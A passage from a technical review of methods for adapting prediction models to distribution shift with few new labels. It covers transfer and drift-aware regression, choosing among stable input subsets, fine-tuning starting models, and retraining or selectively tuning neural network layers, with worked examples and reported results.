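| h² above R(m) | R(m), as with the new data alone |

With α = 2, κ = 3, 2,000 old curves and 150 new ones, R(n) is 0.009 and R(m) is 0.044 (ignoring constants). The old data then help as long as h is below about 0.21.

Hu and Lin set the penalty in the second step to zero for large changes, which explains the third row. The correction then cancels the old coefficients completely, leaving a least-squares fit to the new data that takes only the principal components from the old data. This works because a few components are enough to describe smooth curves, so the new data can determine all the coefficients. With 500 unrelated inputs and 150 cases, least squares has no unique solution, so the analyst cannot simply set the penalty to zero.

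The guarantee also requires a penalty suited to h, and the analyst does not know h. In simulations with 150 new curves, Hu and Lin chose the settings by cross-validation, and their method did better than using the new data alone in every scenario, even when h was 2,000. But when the old curves had different principal components from the new ones, the method did worse than using the new data alone, even though some of the old datasets had slope functions close to the new one.

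For such cases they propose an adaptive version, which ranks the old datasets and combines candidate fits much as Trans-Lasso does. When none of the old datasets had the right components, it performed about as well as fitting the new data alone, or slightly worse. They also predicted one month's stock returns from the previous month's price curve in 11 sectors with 30 to 104 stocks each. In almost all sectors, the adaptive version had a lower error than a fit to the sector's own data. Using all the other sectors without selection often gave a much higher error.

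### Preparing for further change

All these methods are meant to estimate the relation that holds now. But a hospital may use the updated model for years, and the relation can change again in that time. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (Xiong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduces ADAPT, a method that is meant to account for both the present relation and later changes. It needs only the coefficients of earlier models, not the old patient records.

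1. Fit a separate model to each past period, and one to half of the current data.
2. Form all mixtures of these models, that is, all averages of their coefficient vectors with nonnegative weights that add up to one. Keep the mixtures whose loss on the other half of the current data is at most τ. This limit is halfway between the loss of the current model and the loss of the best mixture of past models.
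3. Among the mixtures that remain, choose the one closest to the current model, with distance measured by the effect on predictions.

Xiong and colleagues derive the third step from a worst-case problem. They treat the retained mixtures as plausible future relations and choose the model that approximately maximizes the smallest improvement over the current model across those relations. The maximin effect follows the same logic, but with a constant prediction as the baseline instead of the current model.

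The three steps make ADAPT a form of shrinkage towards the past models. If the current model has a lower loss on the held-out half than the best mixture of past models, it is within the limit, and the third step returns it unchanged. Otherwise, ADAPT moves it towards the past models until the difference in loss has halved. A larger τ allows more possible futures, which Xiong and colleagues describe as more cautious, but it can only bring the result closer to the current model.

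In the simulations, 100 coefficients evolved over 15 periods, with 2,000 cases in each past period. With 200 current cases, ADAPT predicted current outcomes as well as transGLM and better than the other methods. With 600 or more, transGLM predicted worse than the model fitted to current data alone, while ADAPT's performance approached that model's. In its worst later period, ADAPT also did better than all the alternatives at every sample size. However, the simulated coefficients were mostly weighted averages of earlier ones plus random shocks, which is close to what ADAPT assumes.

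The test on real data used the health records of 412,943 patients with mental-health diagnoses at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston. The task was to predict a suicide attempt within a year from 103 clinical features and basic demographic data. During the study period, US hospitals switched to a new system of diagnosis codes and the pandemic began. The table gives the mean area under the curve for models tested in the year of their latest training data, and for earlier models tested on data from 2020. The last column gives the share of a new model's advantage over chance that eight-year-old models lost on average.

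| Method | Same year | Earlier models, tested on 2020 | Loss after eight years |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 0.815 | 0.881 | 7.7% |
| Pooling all years | 0.800 | 0.846 | 12.1% |
| transGLM | 0.794 | 0.850 | 18.0% |
| Current year only | 0.763 | 0.829 | over 17% |
| Maximin effect | 0.730 | 0.808 | 5.2% |

ADAPT had the best predictions both immediately and later. The maximin effect's performance declined more slowly but started much lower. The ranking was similar when Xiong and colleagues applied the Boston models to patients at Duke University's hospitals in the same year. ADAPT scored 0.846, transGLM 0.821 and pooling 0.818.

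Simple pooling came second in the same-year test in Boston, ahead of the more elaborate transGLM. This suggests that the relation changed slowly enough in most years for the benefit of a larger sample to outweigh the harm from outdated cases. The results are weaker evidence about very small adaptation samples, because each year from 2010 to 2020 had between about 14,000 and 40,000 eligible patients.

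The area under the curve also measures only how well the model ranks patients. Xiong and colleagues included all patients with a suicide attempt but only 20 other patients for each one, which distorts the average risk. A hospital that wanted to use the predicted probabilities would still have to recalibrate the model.

ADAPT assumes that future relations will resemble mixtures of past and present ones and that the distribution of the inputs will stay the same. The change in diagnosis codes violated the second assumption, but ADAPT still did well. The first assumption is harder to check in advance, and Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that an unprecedented event, such as a new pandemic, would require additional methods.

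## Using a few new labels to choose among candidate stable models

Historical data often can't settle which inputs have a stable relation with the outcome. An analyst can fit one model on the historical data for each plausible set of inputs, then use the few new labels only to choose among these models. In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) work out when this succeeds for linear regression. Each of their candidates is a least-squares fit on a subset of the inputs.

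### Eight candidates for a skin-cancer score

Their example predicts skin cancer from two causes and two symptoms. In the numerical version, the outcome is the sum of the two causes plus noise, and each symptom equals the outcome plus its own noise. Both causes and all the noise terms have variance 1. In the new population, the mean of each cause is higher by s. Symptom A is also higher by s, on average, for the same severity of disease, as could happen if it depends on skin tone. Symptom B's relationship to the disease is unchanged.

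The sum of the causes, symptom A and symptom B are three equally accurate measurements of the outcome. The best formula for the old population averages them, which reduces the mean squared error from 1 to 1/3. In the new population symptom A reads s too high, so the average is off by s/3 and the error becomes

$$\frac{1}{3}+\frac{s^2}{9}.$$

Without symptom A, the error is 1/2 whatever the shift.

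Suppose the analyst has two historical datasets that differ only in the average of cause 1. Invariant causal prediction, which tests every subset of inputs for stability, then accepts all eight subsets that contain cause 1. The table gives each subset's error in the new population, calculated from the model.

| Inputs | s = 0 | s = 1.2 | s = 2 | s = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.78 | 1.33 |
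| Both causes, symptom B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cause 1, both symptoms | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Both causes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Both causes, symptom A | 0.50 | 0.86 | 1.50 | 2.75 |
| Cause 1, either symptom | 0.67 | 0.83 | 1.11 | 1.67 |
| Cause 1 alone | 2.00 | 3.44 | 6.00 | 11.00 |

Invariant causal prediction would keep only cause 1, the one input that all eight subsets share, and the model that uses cause 1 alone is the worst candidate at every shift.

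The best candidate depends on s, which the analyst doesn't know. Using all four inputs is best for shifts below about 1, and leaving out symptom A is best above about 1.6. In between, cause 1 with both symptoms is best, although this subset is not stable. Leaving out cause 2 makes its predictions too low, symptom A makes them too high, and the two errors partly cancel. New labels measure accuracy in the new period, so using them to choose a model can select one that will fail after the next change.

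The example illustrates the choice among subsets well, but re-estimating the full model's constant would work better for it, because only that constant has changed. With m new labels, the error would be about 1/3 + 1/(3m), which is below 0.5 when m is at least 3.

### How causal knowledge shortens the list

A causal graph records which variables directly affect which others. Suppose the analyst knows the graph and which variables' mechanisms have changed, and there are no hidden common causes. The analyst can then find the largest stable subset by removing every direct effect of the outcome whose mechanism has changed, along with everything downstream of those effects. In the example, this removes symptom A and keeps the rest.

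The list grows when the analyst knows less. An analyst who isn't sure about symptom B has two candidates, the causes alone and the causes plus symptom B. An analyst with only the tests on the two historical datasets has eight, and one with no information has all 16 subsets. Hidden common causes can also lengthen the list. When they are present, p inputs can have as many as $2^{p/4}$ largest stable subsets, or 32 for 20 inputs, even if the analyst fully knows the graph and the changes.

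Kostin and colleagues always add the model that uses all the inputs to the candidates, since it may be best if little has changed. Their guarantees hold for any list of subsets of inputs, even one with no stable subset.

### Discarding candidates in two steps

The procedure first splits the new labels into two halves.

1. Fit a new-data-only model on the first half. Discard every candidate whose predictions differ from that model's, in mean square, by more than a constant times p/m. If no candidate survives, use the new-data-only model.
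2. On the second half, compute a weighted average of the surviving candidates that favours those with low error. Discard every candidate whose predictions differ from the average by more than a constant times log(J)/m, where J is the number of survivors. Repeat this until no more candidates drop out, then use the average. If all of them drop out in one round, use the one closest to the average.

The first step guards against negative transfer. With enough labels, the new-data-only model is within an error of order p/m of the best linear model, so a candidate far from the new-data-only model must be poor. Any candidate that passes this step is at worst a constant factor less accurate than the new-data-only model.

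That constant can matter in small samples, because the first step uses only half the labels. With ten Gaussian inputs, a model fitted only to the new data has an excess error of 0.26 times the noise variance with 50 labels and 0.71 times with 25. In their experiments, Kostin and colleagues avoid this increase in error by refitting on all the new labels whenever every candidate fails the first step.

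The theory requires on the order of p log p labels, however accurate the result has to be. A model fitted only to the new data needs about 100 labels per coefficient to bring its excess error down to 1% of the noise variance. Choosing from a list can reach the same accuracy with far fewer labels if one candidate is that good and the others are clearly worse. The history also has to be long, because errors in the fitted candidates make them harder to tell apart. In the bound, this effect shrinks only like $\sqrt{p/n}$, so the number of historical cases n has to grow with the square of the number of new labels m. For ten inputs, eight candidates and 50 labels, this means about 5,800 historical cases, ignoring constants.

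### How far apart the candidates must be

Call the amount by which a candidate's error in the new period exceeds the best candidate's its margin. If the history is long and the best candidate is close to the best possible linear model, the procedure discards every candidate whose margin is above the order of

$$\frac{\log J}{m}.$$

For eight candidates and 50 labels this is 2.08/50 = 0.042, leaving out constants. The usual guarantee for ordinary validation, which keeps the candidate with the lowest average error on the new cases, requires a margin of order

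$$\sqrt{\frac{\log J}{m}},$$

or 0.20. Bringing that down to 0.042 would take about 1,200 labels.

To see where the square root comes from, suppose the noise has variance 1, one model always predicts 0.5 too high and another 0.6 too low. The first model's expected squared error is lower by 0.36 − 0.25 = 0.11. But noise that pushes an outcome up favours the first model, and noise that pushes it down favours the second. The predictions are 1.1 apart, so with 50 labels the difference between the two average squared errors has a standard error of 2 × 1.1/√50 = 0.31, almost three times the margin of 0.11. This standard error depends on the gap between the predictions, which can be large even when the margin is tiny.

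Averaging the two models avoids the problem. The average is only 0.05 too low, which is much better than either model. This is why the second step measures the candidates against an average instead of the apparent winner.

Ordinary validation does better when one candidate is exactly right. If the other candidate is off by g, the margin is g² and its standard error is 2g/√m, so the standard error shrinks with the margin. The margin exceeds one standard error once it is above 4/m, or 0.08 with 50 labels. The sharper margin of Kostin and colleagues also assumes that the best candidate has little excess error, and ordinary validation should then need a margin of the same order. Comparing 0.042 with 0.20 therefore overstates the gain from their procedure.

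In the skin-cancer example, the assumption fails for large shifts. The best subset omits symptom A, which would still be useful after a correction, and so has an excess error of 1/6. The theorem then guarantees removal only for candidates whose margin is at least of order 1/6 + 0.04. At s = 2, the runner-up is only 0.06 worse than the best candidate and may well remain, though keeping it does little harm.

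Kostin and colleagues also prove, for two candidates and unlimited historical data, that no method can reliably exploit smaller margins. With fewer new labels than a constant divided by the margin, every selection rule has cases in which it picks the worse candidate with at least some fixed probability. Methods that combine the candidates, or use the new labels in any other way, still have cases in which their excess error is at least an eighth of the margin with a fixed probability. Whether longer lists require the factor log J is an open question.

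If one of two models is exactly right and the noise is Gaussian with variance 1, the best possible test on 50 labels picks the wrong model 31% of the time at a margin of 0.02 and 6% of the time at a margin of 0.2. When the margin is below the threshold, the analyst is close to guessing, but choosing the wrong model adds no more than the margin to the prediction error.

The bounds also imply that causal knowledge can greatly reduce the number of labels needed, because it shortens the list of candidate subsets. Without such knowledge, the list contains all $2^p$ subsets. The logarithm of that number is about 0.69p, so choosing among them takes about as many labels as estimating p coefficients from scratch. In simulations of the skin-cancer example with only four labels, the procedure did poorly at medium shifts, and longer lists made it worse. With eight labels, its error came much closer to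 the stable subset's error of 0.5.

### Tests on light measurements, images and genes

Kostin and colleagues tested the two-step procedure on the light tunnel, the optical device that Lazzaretto and colleagues also used. They took 10,000 measurements from each of three settings of the device, and their candidates were the subsets of inputs that passed the tests of invariant causal prediction. The new setting differed strongly from the old ones. Across 50 repetitions with 6,000 test measurements, the model fitted to the pooled old data had the largest error, and the model that used only the inputs shared by all the accepted subsets did better. The two-step procedure had a low error even with few labels, and it beat ordinary validation when more labels were available.

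In a second test, they predicted the brightness of the lights from photographs of the tunnel. A pretrained image model, CLIP, turned each photograph into 512 numbers. The 21 candidates came from three training methods, each applied to all seven combinations of three old settings. Ordinary validation did worse than the new-data-only fit, even though that fit was one of the options it could choose. Only the two-step procedure successfully switched from the best candidate to the new-data-only fit as the number of labels grew. This test had only five repetitions.

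The third test shows that a short list of candidates can be hard to obtain. The task was to predict the activity of one gene from that of nine others, using data from experiments that each suppressed a different gene. Invariant causal prediction rejected all 512 subsets of the nine genes, probably because many unobserved genes affect the observed ones. Kostin and colleagues therefore had to keep every subset as a candidate. The natural logarithm of 512 is 6.2, so the bound for choosing among them is hardly better than the bound for estimating nine coefficients.

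The procedure also needs values for its two constants. In these tests, Kostin and colleagues set them to an upper estimate of the noise variance, which worked best in practice but may not satisfy the conditions of their theorem.

### Fine-tuning from several starting models

Selection alone leaves a candidate's old coefficients unchanged. Ha and Chen (2025), in *When few labeled target data suffice*, also re-estimate part of each candidate before choosing one. They study problems in which the outcome causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms. For each of three kinds of change, they derive a starting model and a small set of directions to re-estimate.

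| What changes | What stays stable | Starting model | What to re-estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hidden disturbance affects inputs and outcome | How the outcome acts on the inputs, and the inputs on each other | Old data, only directions with unchanged input covariances | The directions of the disturbance |
| The links between a few inputs and the others | The direct effect of the outcome on the inputs, and the noise | Ordinary least squares on old data | A few coefficients, with an absolute penalty |
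| How the outcome acts on the inputs | The links among the inputs, and the noise | Old data, only directions that respond to the outcome in the same way in every old dataset | The directions in which the old datasets differ, plus one |

If r directions have changed, the excess error is of order r/m, as with the divided fit, ignoring logarithmic factors and the error from finite old data. No method has a better worst-case order. Handling the first kind of change also requires many unlabelled inputs from the new period, as does the method of Dharmakeerthi and colleagues. Handling the second requires roughly p²/r historical cases, or 2,000 if five of 100 inputs have changed.

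In the third situation, a starting model built by matching the input distribution across periods can fail badly. Wu et al. (2025), in *Prominent Roles of Conditionally Invariant Components in Domain Adaptation*, trace such failures to label-flipping features, whose relation with the outcome reverses between the periods.

An analyst who doesn't know which kind of change has occurred can fine-tune from each of the starting models and choose among the results by ordinary validation on separate new labels. With four old datasets, this gives nine candidates. In the error bound, choosing among them with 100 validation labels adds a term of order √(log 9/100) = 0.15, which is larger than the 5/100 = 0.05 added by re-estimating five directions from another 100 labels.

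In simulations, choosing among the candidates added much less error, because the candidates differed widely. The table shows excess errors with 100 inputs, 100 labels for fitting and 100 for choosing. The last row is calculated from Ha and Chen's results for fits to 2,000 or more new labels and from the Gaussian error formula.

| | Hidden disturbance, 5 directions | Changed links, 5 inputs | Changed effect of outcome, 4 directions |
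|---|---|---|---|
| All old data pooled | 145 | 2.67 | 5.68 |
| Matching starting model | 24.9 | 1.82 | 0.84 |
| Same model, fine-tuned | 0.28 | 0.075 | 0.15 |
| Chosen by validation | 0.43 | 0.075 | 0.13 |
| New data only, all 200 labels | 3.3 | 0.25 | 2.2 |

Ha and Chen's own new-data-only fit had errors above 1,000 in these settings, but it is a weak baseline because 100 labels barely determine 100 coefficients. The calculated row is a fairer comparison, and fine-tuning still has clearly lower error.

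On the light tunnel, the old data gave no overall advantage. The task was to predict the red light's setting from ten other variables, with 40 labels for fitting and 40 for choosing. The chosen models had errors of 0.046, 0.050 and 0.057 under the three kinds of change, compared with 0.054, 0.054 and 0.066 for a new-data-only fit on 40 labels. But if the new-data-only fit used all 80 labels, the Gaussian formula predicts its errors would be about 0.047, 0.045 and 0.057.

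Some candidates predicted badly when the links between inputs changed. Pooling the old datasets gave an error of 43.9. Fine-tuning from a starting point unsuited to this change left errors of 5.3 and 29.6, because the correction could adjust the model in only a few directions, and those were unsuitable. Validation kept the analyst from using these candidates.

### Reusing a mechanism with different inputs

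Sometimes the way inputs combine to produce the outcome is stable even though no subset of the inputs has a stable relation with it. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2025), in *Adapting, Fast and Slow*, give an example with digits from 0 to 9. The outcome is the last digit of $X_1 - X_2$ in the old period and of $X_3 - X_2$ in the new period, with a random error 9% of the time in both. Every subset of the inputs relates differently to the outcome in the two periods. An analyst who knows which inputs play which role can still learn noisy subtraction from the old data and apply it to $X_3$ and $X_2$ without any new labels.

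An analyst who doesn't know the roles can try them all by pairing every ordered choice of old inputs with every ordered choice of new inputs of the same length, and also fitting each choice of new inputs on new data alone. This gives at most 98 models, however many values the variables can take, and the analyst can use held-out new labels to choose among them. By contrast, a full table for the new period would need separate probabilities for each of the 1,000 combinations of three digits.

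The theory extends this to outcomes that arise through a chain of steps, each of which applies some mechanism to earlier results. The stable parts are the mechanisms, or modules, while their order and inputs can change. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim assume that there are no hidden common causes and that every combination of values can occur. If the analyst knows which old mechanism each step uses, the errors of the matched steps shrink with the amount of old data, and only unmatched steps depend on the new labels. If the analyst has to find the chain by validation, the added error is of order

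$$\sqrt{\frac{L^3\log L}{m}},$$

where L is the length of the chain. Adaptation is therefore fast only if L is below about the cube root of m, which is ten steps for 1,000 labels.

The length depends on which modules the old data contain. The construction needs 300 steps to compute the greatest common divisor of two numbers with 100 possible values if the old data contain maximum, minimum and subtraction. It needs only 21 steps if the old data also contain the remainder after division. The cube of the length then falls from 27 million to about 9,300.

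In tests with ten possible values, the search needed about five labelled cases to come close to a method that was given the right modules, or about 15 if the cases did not include the intermediate steps. When the last step used an operation missing from the old data, the search did as well as the new-data-only fit. Pooling old and new data did worse by one to two nats, giving the correct answer roughly three to seven times less probability. For the greatest common divisor, the search needed about 20 cases to come that close. After 1,000 cases, the new-data-only fit was still 0.13 nats worse than the method given the right modules. All these tests used simulated data, and trying every chain quickly becomes impractical as chains get longer. A faster approximate version was 0.1 to 0.3 nats less accurate.

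### Why pooled training often wins on benchmarks

Kostin and colleagues acknowledge that models restricted to stable inputs often do worse in realistic benchmarks than a plain fit on all the old data. They attribute this to the old data usually not being enough to identify which inputs are stable, and to the stable inputs sometimes being poor predictors. In the skin-cancer example, the best stable subset has an error of 0.50 when nothing has changed, compared with 0.33 for the full model.

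They reply that an analyst with a few new labels does not need to guard against every possible change. The chosen model only has to do well in the one new period that has arrived, so the list of candidates can include models that are not stable, which may predict the new labels better when the change is small.

Ha and Chen's tests on fruit and grain support both the objection and part of the reply. One task was to predict the dry matter of a mango variety from its infrared spectrum, using data on three other varieties. The pooled fit had an error of 0.94, and five methods that look for stable predictors or guard against the worst case had errors between 1.01 and 1.69. Fine-tuning with 60 new labels reduced the error to between 0.62 and 0.66, though the fine-tuned models also used another 120 labels to choose their settings. A fit on the same 60 labels alone reached 0.65, so almost all of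 the gain for this variety came from the labels.

The old data were more useful when the task was to predict the moisture of corn measured on a different instrument. With 24 labels for fitting and 12 for choosing among candidates, the selected model had an average error of 0.020, compared with 0.028 for the pooled fit and 0.036 for a model fitted to 24 new labels alone. A model fitted only to new data needed 56 labels to reach 0.020.

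## Nonlinear models and neural networks

In a linear model, an analyst can rotate the coordinate axes, fix the coefficients along some directions, and re-estimate the rest. A neural network has no such axes because its predictions depend on products of weights from different layers. Analysts therefore hold larger parts fixed: whole sub-models, groups of features, or layers.

### Fixed components with changing weights

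Suppose the letting agency has two kinds of tenants. Commuters pay according to the old rule, with 40 dollars off per kilometre, and people who work from home pay according to the new one, with 10 dollars off. If the share of home workers rises, the average rent of a given flat changes although neither rule has changed. Matsuno (2025), in *Source Component Shift Adaptation via Offline Decomposition and Online Mixing Approach*, models this kind of change as a mixture,

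$$p_t(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{k,t}\,p_k(x,y),$$

in which the K components $p_k$ stay fixed and only their weights $w_{k,t}$ vary over time.

The best prediction is then a weighted average of the components' predictions. The weights depend on the flat as well as the date, since home workers may be more common in outlying flats. Matsuno uses

$$f_t(x) = \sum_k r_{k,t}(x)\,h_k(x), \qquad r_{k,t}(x) \propto \exp\big(u_{k,t} + v_k(x)\big),$$

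where a neural network supplies the predictions $h_k(x)$ and $v_k(x)$ is the logarithm of a normal density that describes the inputs typical of component k. Only $u_{k,t}$ changes over time. Adding the same constant to every $u_{k,t}$ has no effect, so K − 1 numbers describe the drift.

The historical data do not record which component each case came from. Matsuno therefore fits the model offline with the expectation–maximization (EM) algorithm:

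1. For each historical case, calculate the probability that each component produced it, given the current weights and how closely each component predicts the outcome.
2. Improve h, v and u by gradient steps, counting each case towards each component in proportion to these probabilities. One penalty discourages abrupt changes in u, and another limits the number of active components.
3. Repeat both steps until the fit stops improving. Do this for every K from 2 to 10 and keep the K that gives held-out historical cases the highest likelihood.

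For example, a flat of 60 square metres, 16 kilometres out, rents for 1,370 dollars. The commuters' rule predicts 1,160 dollars and the home workers' rule predicts 1,400. If the two rules have equal starting weights and the noise has a standard deviation of 150 dollars, the probability that the tenant is a home worker is 72%.

In the new period, h and v stay fixed. After each new outcome, the method moves u a step in the direction that would have reduced the squared error. It runs eleven versions of this update, with step sizes from 0.01 to 10.24, and gives the more successful versions more influence.

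The method assumes that every component had some weight at some point in the history. If both kinds of tenants rent the same mix of flats, changing the weights can produce any discount between 10 and 40 dollars per kilometre but none outside that range. If all past tenants were commuters, no choice of weights gives the new rule.

Matsuno tested the method on six regression datasets. The table gives the total squared error over about 1,000 test cases, averaged over 30 trials. The outcomes have a variance of one, so predicting the mean would give a total of roughly 1,000.

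| Dataset | No adaptation | Best other method | Fixed components, new weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bike sharing | 444 | 422 | 138 |
| Tetouan electricity use | 173 | 120 | 51 |
| Birmingham car parks | 310 | 132 | 159 |
| Solar radiation | 328 | 156 | 167 |
| Fine particles in air | 629 | 355 | 397 |
| Seoul bike rentals | 376 | 308 | 319 |

The method's error was 67.4% lower than the best alternative's on the first dataset and 57.1% lower on the second. The method did 20.5% worse on the car parks, and the differences on the other three datasets were not statistically significant.

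Matsuno took 4,000 consecutive cases and moved five blocks of about 200 from within the sequence to the end as test data. This design favours the method because the historical data include cases from just before and just after each test block, which makes an entirely new component unlikely. The results show how well the method handles changes that recur.

Of the alternatives, SEGA came closest to fitting only new data. It trains a new network on every 100 cases and predicts with one of its stored networks. Its total error was between 1,292 and 6,640, worse than predicting the mean. But new networks helped on the car parks, where the best alternative, Condor, also trains networks during the test period. When Matsuno prevented this, Condor's error rose from 132 to 587.

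### Adapting unstable features without new labels

In the skin-cancer example of Kostin and colleagues, the best stable model left out a symptom that would still have been useful after a correction. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (Eastwood and colleagues, 2023) shows how a classifier can make such a correction without new labels.

A feature is stable here if the probability of each outcome given that feature is the same in every environment. The method needs a stable feature that carries some information about the outcome. Its main condition is that the stable and unstable features are independent among cases with the same outcome. The two features can still be correlated overall, because both are related to the outcome.

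Suppose half of all patients have a disease. Test S agrees with the true diagnosis 75% of the time in every period. Test U used to agree 70% to 95% of the time, but after a change of equipment it agrees only 10% of the time. An analyst has both test results for many new patients but no diagnoses, so they do not know about the change.

Let a be the unknown share of diseased patients among those with a positive test U. By the independence condition, test S is positive for 75% of the diseased patients in this group and 25% of the healthy ones. The share of the group with a positive test S is therefore 0.75a + 0.25(1 − a). The analyst observes a share of 30%, so a is 0.10.

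In general, the stable model gives each new case a provisional label $\hat Y$. If $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_0$ are the shares of correct provisional labels among true positives and true negatives, then

$$\Pr(Y=1\mid U) = \frac{\Pr(\hat Y=1\mid U)+\epsilon_0-1}{\epsilon_0+\epsilon_1-1}.$$

The analyst can calculate $\epsilon_0$ and $\epsilon_1$ from the stable model's probabilities for the new cases, provided that these probabilities are accurate. The independence condition also determines how to combine the two features:

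$$\text{logit}\Pr(Y=1\mid S,U) = \text{logit}\Pr(Y=1\mid S) + \text{logit}\Pr(Y=1\mid U) - \text{logit}\Pr(Y=1),$$

where logit stands for the log-odds. For a patient with two positive tests this is 1.10 − 2.20 − 0 = −1.10, or a 25% risk. If S is positive and U negative, the risk is 96%. Accuracy rises to 90%, compared with 75% for test S alone and 10% for a classifier that continues to trust test U.

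Unlabelled cases contain less information than labelled ones. In this example, estimating *a* from 1,000 undiagnosed patients with a positive test U is about as precise as estimating it from 107 diagnosed ones.

The correction can be badly wrong if the condition fails. Suppose test U now always shows the opposite of test S. No patient with a positive U then has a positive S, and the formula gives a = −0.5. The algorithm of Eastwood and colleagues replaces negative values with zero, so it would treat all these patients as healthy, although 25% have the disease. An analyst who saw the −0.5 could tell that something was wrong, but a milder violation would give a plausible wrong answer. With some new diagnoses, the analyst can instead fit the effect of U directly, using the stable model's log-odds as an offset.

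In a simulation with the same percentages, adaptation raised accuracy from 74.7% to 89.2%. Another test used images of digits whose colour had become misleading. Adaptation raised accuracy from 70.6% to 88.1%, close to the 89.9% of a network trained on labelled images from the new environment. Ordinary training on the old images gave 27.9%. In a simulation that violated the independence condition, the method still reached 88.6%. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that the violation may have been weak in the test environment.

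The gains were smaller on more realistic images. When the style changed, for example from photographs to sketches, adaptation added two to three points. On tissue images from different hospitals, all the methods performed about equally well after careful tuning. These tests compare environments rather than successive periods.

### Retraining the last layer

Most classification networks end in a layer that amounts to a logistic regression. The earlier layers turn an image or text into a list of features, and the last layer weights them. If the features are still adequate after a change, the analyst can freeze the earlier layers and re-estimate only the last layer's weights.

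In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested this on datasets with a misleading cue. One dataset requires telling waterbirds from landbirds, and only 240 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land or a landbird on water. A network trained on these images relies heavily on the background. They then retrained the network's last layer on a small set with equal numbers of each combination of bird and background.

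The table gives each classifier's accuracy on the group where it did worst. The last column is the nearest equivalent of a model fitted only to new data. It gives the accuracy of networks that other researchers started from a general-purpose pretrained network and trained only on a balanced subset of the training data.

| Task | Original network | Last layer retrained | Balanced subset only |
|---|---|---|---|
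| Type of bird | 74.9% | 92.9% | 89.1% |
| Hair colour in portraits | 46.9% | 88.3% | 85.6% |
| Relation between two sentences | 65.9% | 74.7% | 68.9% |
| Toxic comments | 55.6% | 70.1% | not reported |

Despite the gains, average accuracy weighted by each group's share of the original data fell by 0.7 to 4.9 points, because the cue had been useful for most cases.

Retraining the last layer works when the network has already learned the relevant features. When every bird in the training data appeared on its usual background, the network's worst-group accuracy was 38.4%, but it rose to 94% when the test images had a plain grey background. The network could recognise the birds, but its last layer gave the background too much weight. When an easily recognised digit predicted the label perfectly and the relevant object was a car or truck that was harder to recognise, the features no longer contained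 enough information about the vehicle for retraining to work.

### Choosing which layers to tune

If a camera gets a new lens, the relation between pixels and features changes, but the meaning of the features may stay the same. *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2022) therefore compares the effects of fine-tuning different layers of an existing network, which means continuing to train them on new data.

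In a two-layer network, the layer that needs re-estimating depends on what has drifted. The network predicts $v^\top\phi(Bx)$, where B contains the first-layer weights, v contains the last-layer weights, and φ is a fixed nonlinear function. If the new inputs are Ax for an invertible matrix A and the outcomes are unchanged, replacing B by $BA^{-1}$ restores the old predictions exactly. If instead every outcome is multiplied by t, replacing v by tv is enough.

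Their experiments are consistent with this. The table compares full fine-tuning with tuning only the block of layers that did best on held-out data from the new environment.

| Change | Best part to tune | All layers | Best part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted photographs | first block | 79.9% | 82.8% |
| New subtypes of the same classes | middle block | 79.3% | 81.2% |
| Labels in reverse order | last layer | 85.9% | 93.8% |
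| Hair colour no longer linked to gender | last layer | 82.2% | 86.2% |

The advantage on corrupted photographs shrank as the number of new labels grew. The comparison also depends partly on the optimizer, because the gaps were smaller with a different one on the two datasets where it was tried. On one of these, which contains satellite images from other years and regions, accuracy with the original optimizer was 38.9% after tuning all layers, 44.9% after tuning the last three blocks, and 36.9% after tuning only the last layer.

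Tuning the wrong part can be much worse than tuning everything. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues added noise to the weights of a network's first block. Accuracy was 92.5% after tuning only that block, 87.8% after tuning all layers, and 33.7% after tuning only the last layer. Freezing layers is therefore risky for an analyst who does not know where the change occurred, and comparing the options requires extra labels.

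They also tried an automatic rule that takes larger steps in layers whose gradients are large relative to their weights. It did at least as well as full fine-tuning on all seven datasets where they compared the two, but usually not as well as tuning only the best single block.

*FACT* (2026) describes a weakness of full fine-tuning when labels are scarce. Fine-tuning changes the features only along the input directions that occur in the new cases, but the changed last layer applies to every case. For inputs unlike the new cases, the model therefore combines old features with new weights, which may no longer fit them.

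### Recent tests with few labels

A fair test of freezing compares it with both full fine-tuning and a network trained on the new data alone. In *How Does Distribution Shift Shape Pretraining Gains in Neural PDE Surrogates?*, Pochinapeddi, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) make both comparisons. Their network predicts the airflow around a wing section, which normally takes a computationally intensive simulation. They trained it on 254,909 simulations of one family of wing shapes and adapted it with 1,000 simulations of another. In a harder version, the new simulations also used a different model of turbulence. The table gives the average error in lift.

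| What they trained | New shapes | New shapes and turbulence model |
|---|---|---|
| New network, new data only | 0.0537 | 0.0605 |
| Normalization and output layers | 0.0566 | 0.0602 |
| Small modules added to a frozen network | 0.0412 | 0.0487 |
| Second half of the network | 0.0399 | 0.0493 |
| All layers | 0.0387 | 0.0478 |

Full fine-tuning did best here, unlike in the experiments of Lee and colleagues. Updating only the normalization and output layers was no better than discarding the old network. Freezing the network and adding small modules recovered 83% of the gain from full fine-tuning on the new shapes. The differences between the last three rows are small, and each figure comes from a single sample of new data.

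A control experiment shows that the gain came from the old simulations. Attaching the same modules to a frozen network with random weights gave an error of 0.1117, twice that of a new network. The advantage of pretraining also declined with more data. On the new shapes, 1,000 new simulations with pretraining worked about as well as 3,250 without it, and 10,000 worked about as well as 14,000. With all 36,412, the errors were almost equal, at 0.0262 and 0.0266.

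*Lost in the Non-convex Loss Landscape* (2026) compares full fine-tuning of Timer, a forecasting network pretrained on many time series, with training from scratch. With 5% of the available exchange-rate data, the mean squared error was 0.088 after fine-tuning and 0.272 from scratch. With 20%, the errors were 0.086 and 0.157. On one series of electrical transformer temperatures, the errors were 0.287 and 0.329 with 5% of the data, but the advantage of fine-tuning nearly disappeared with 20%, when they were 0.287 and 0.293. The comparison supports using the old network as a starting point, but it does not test freezing part of it.

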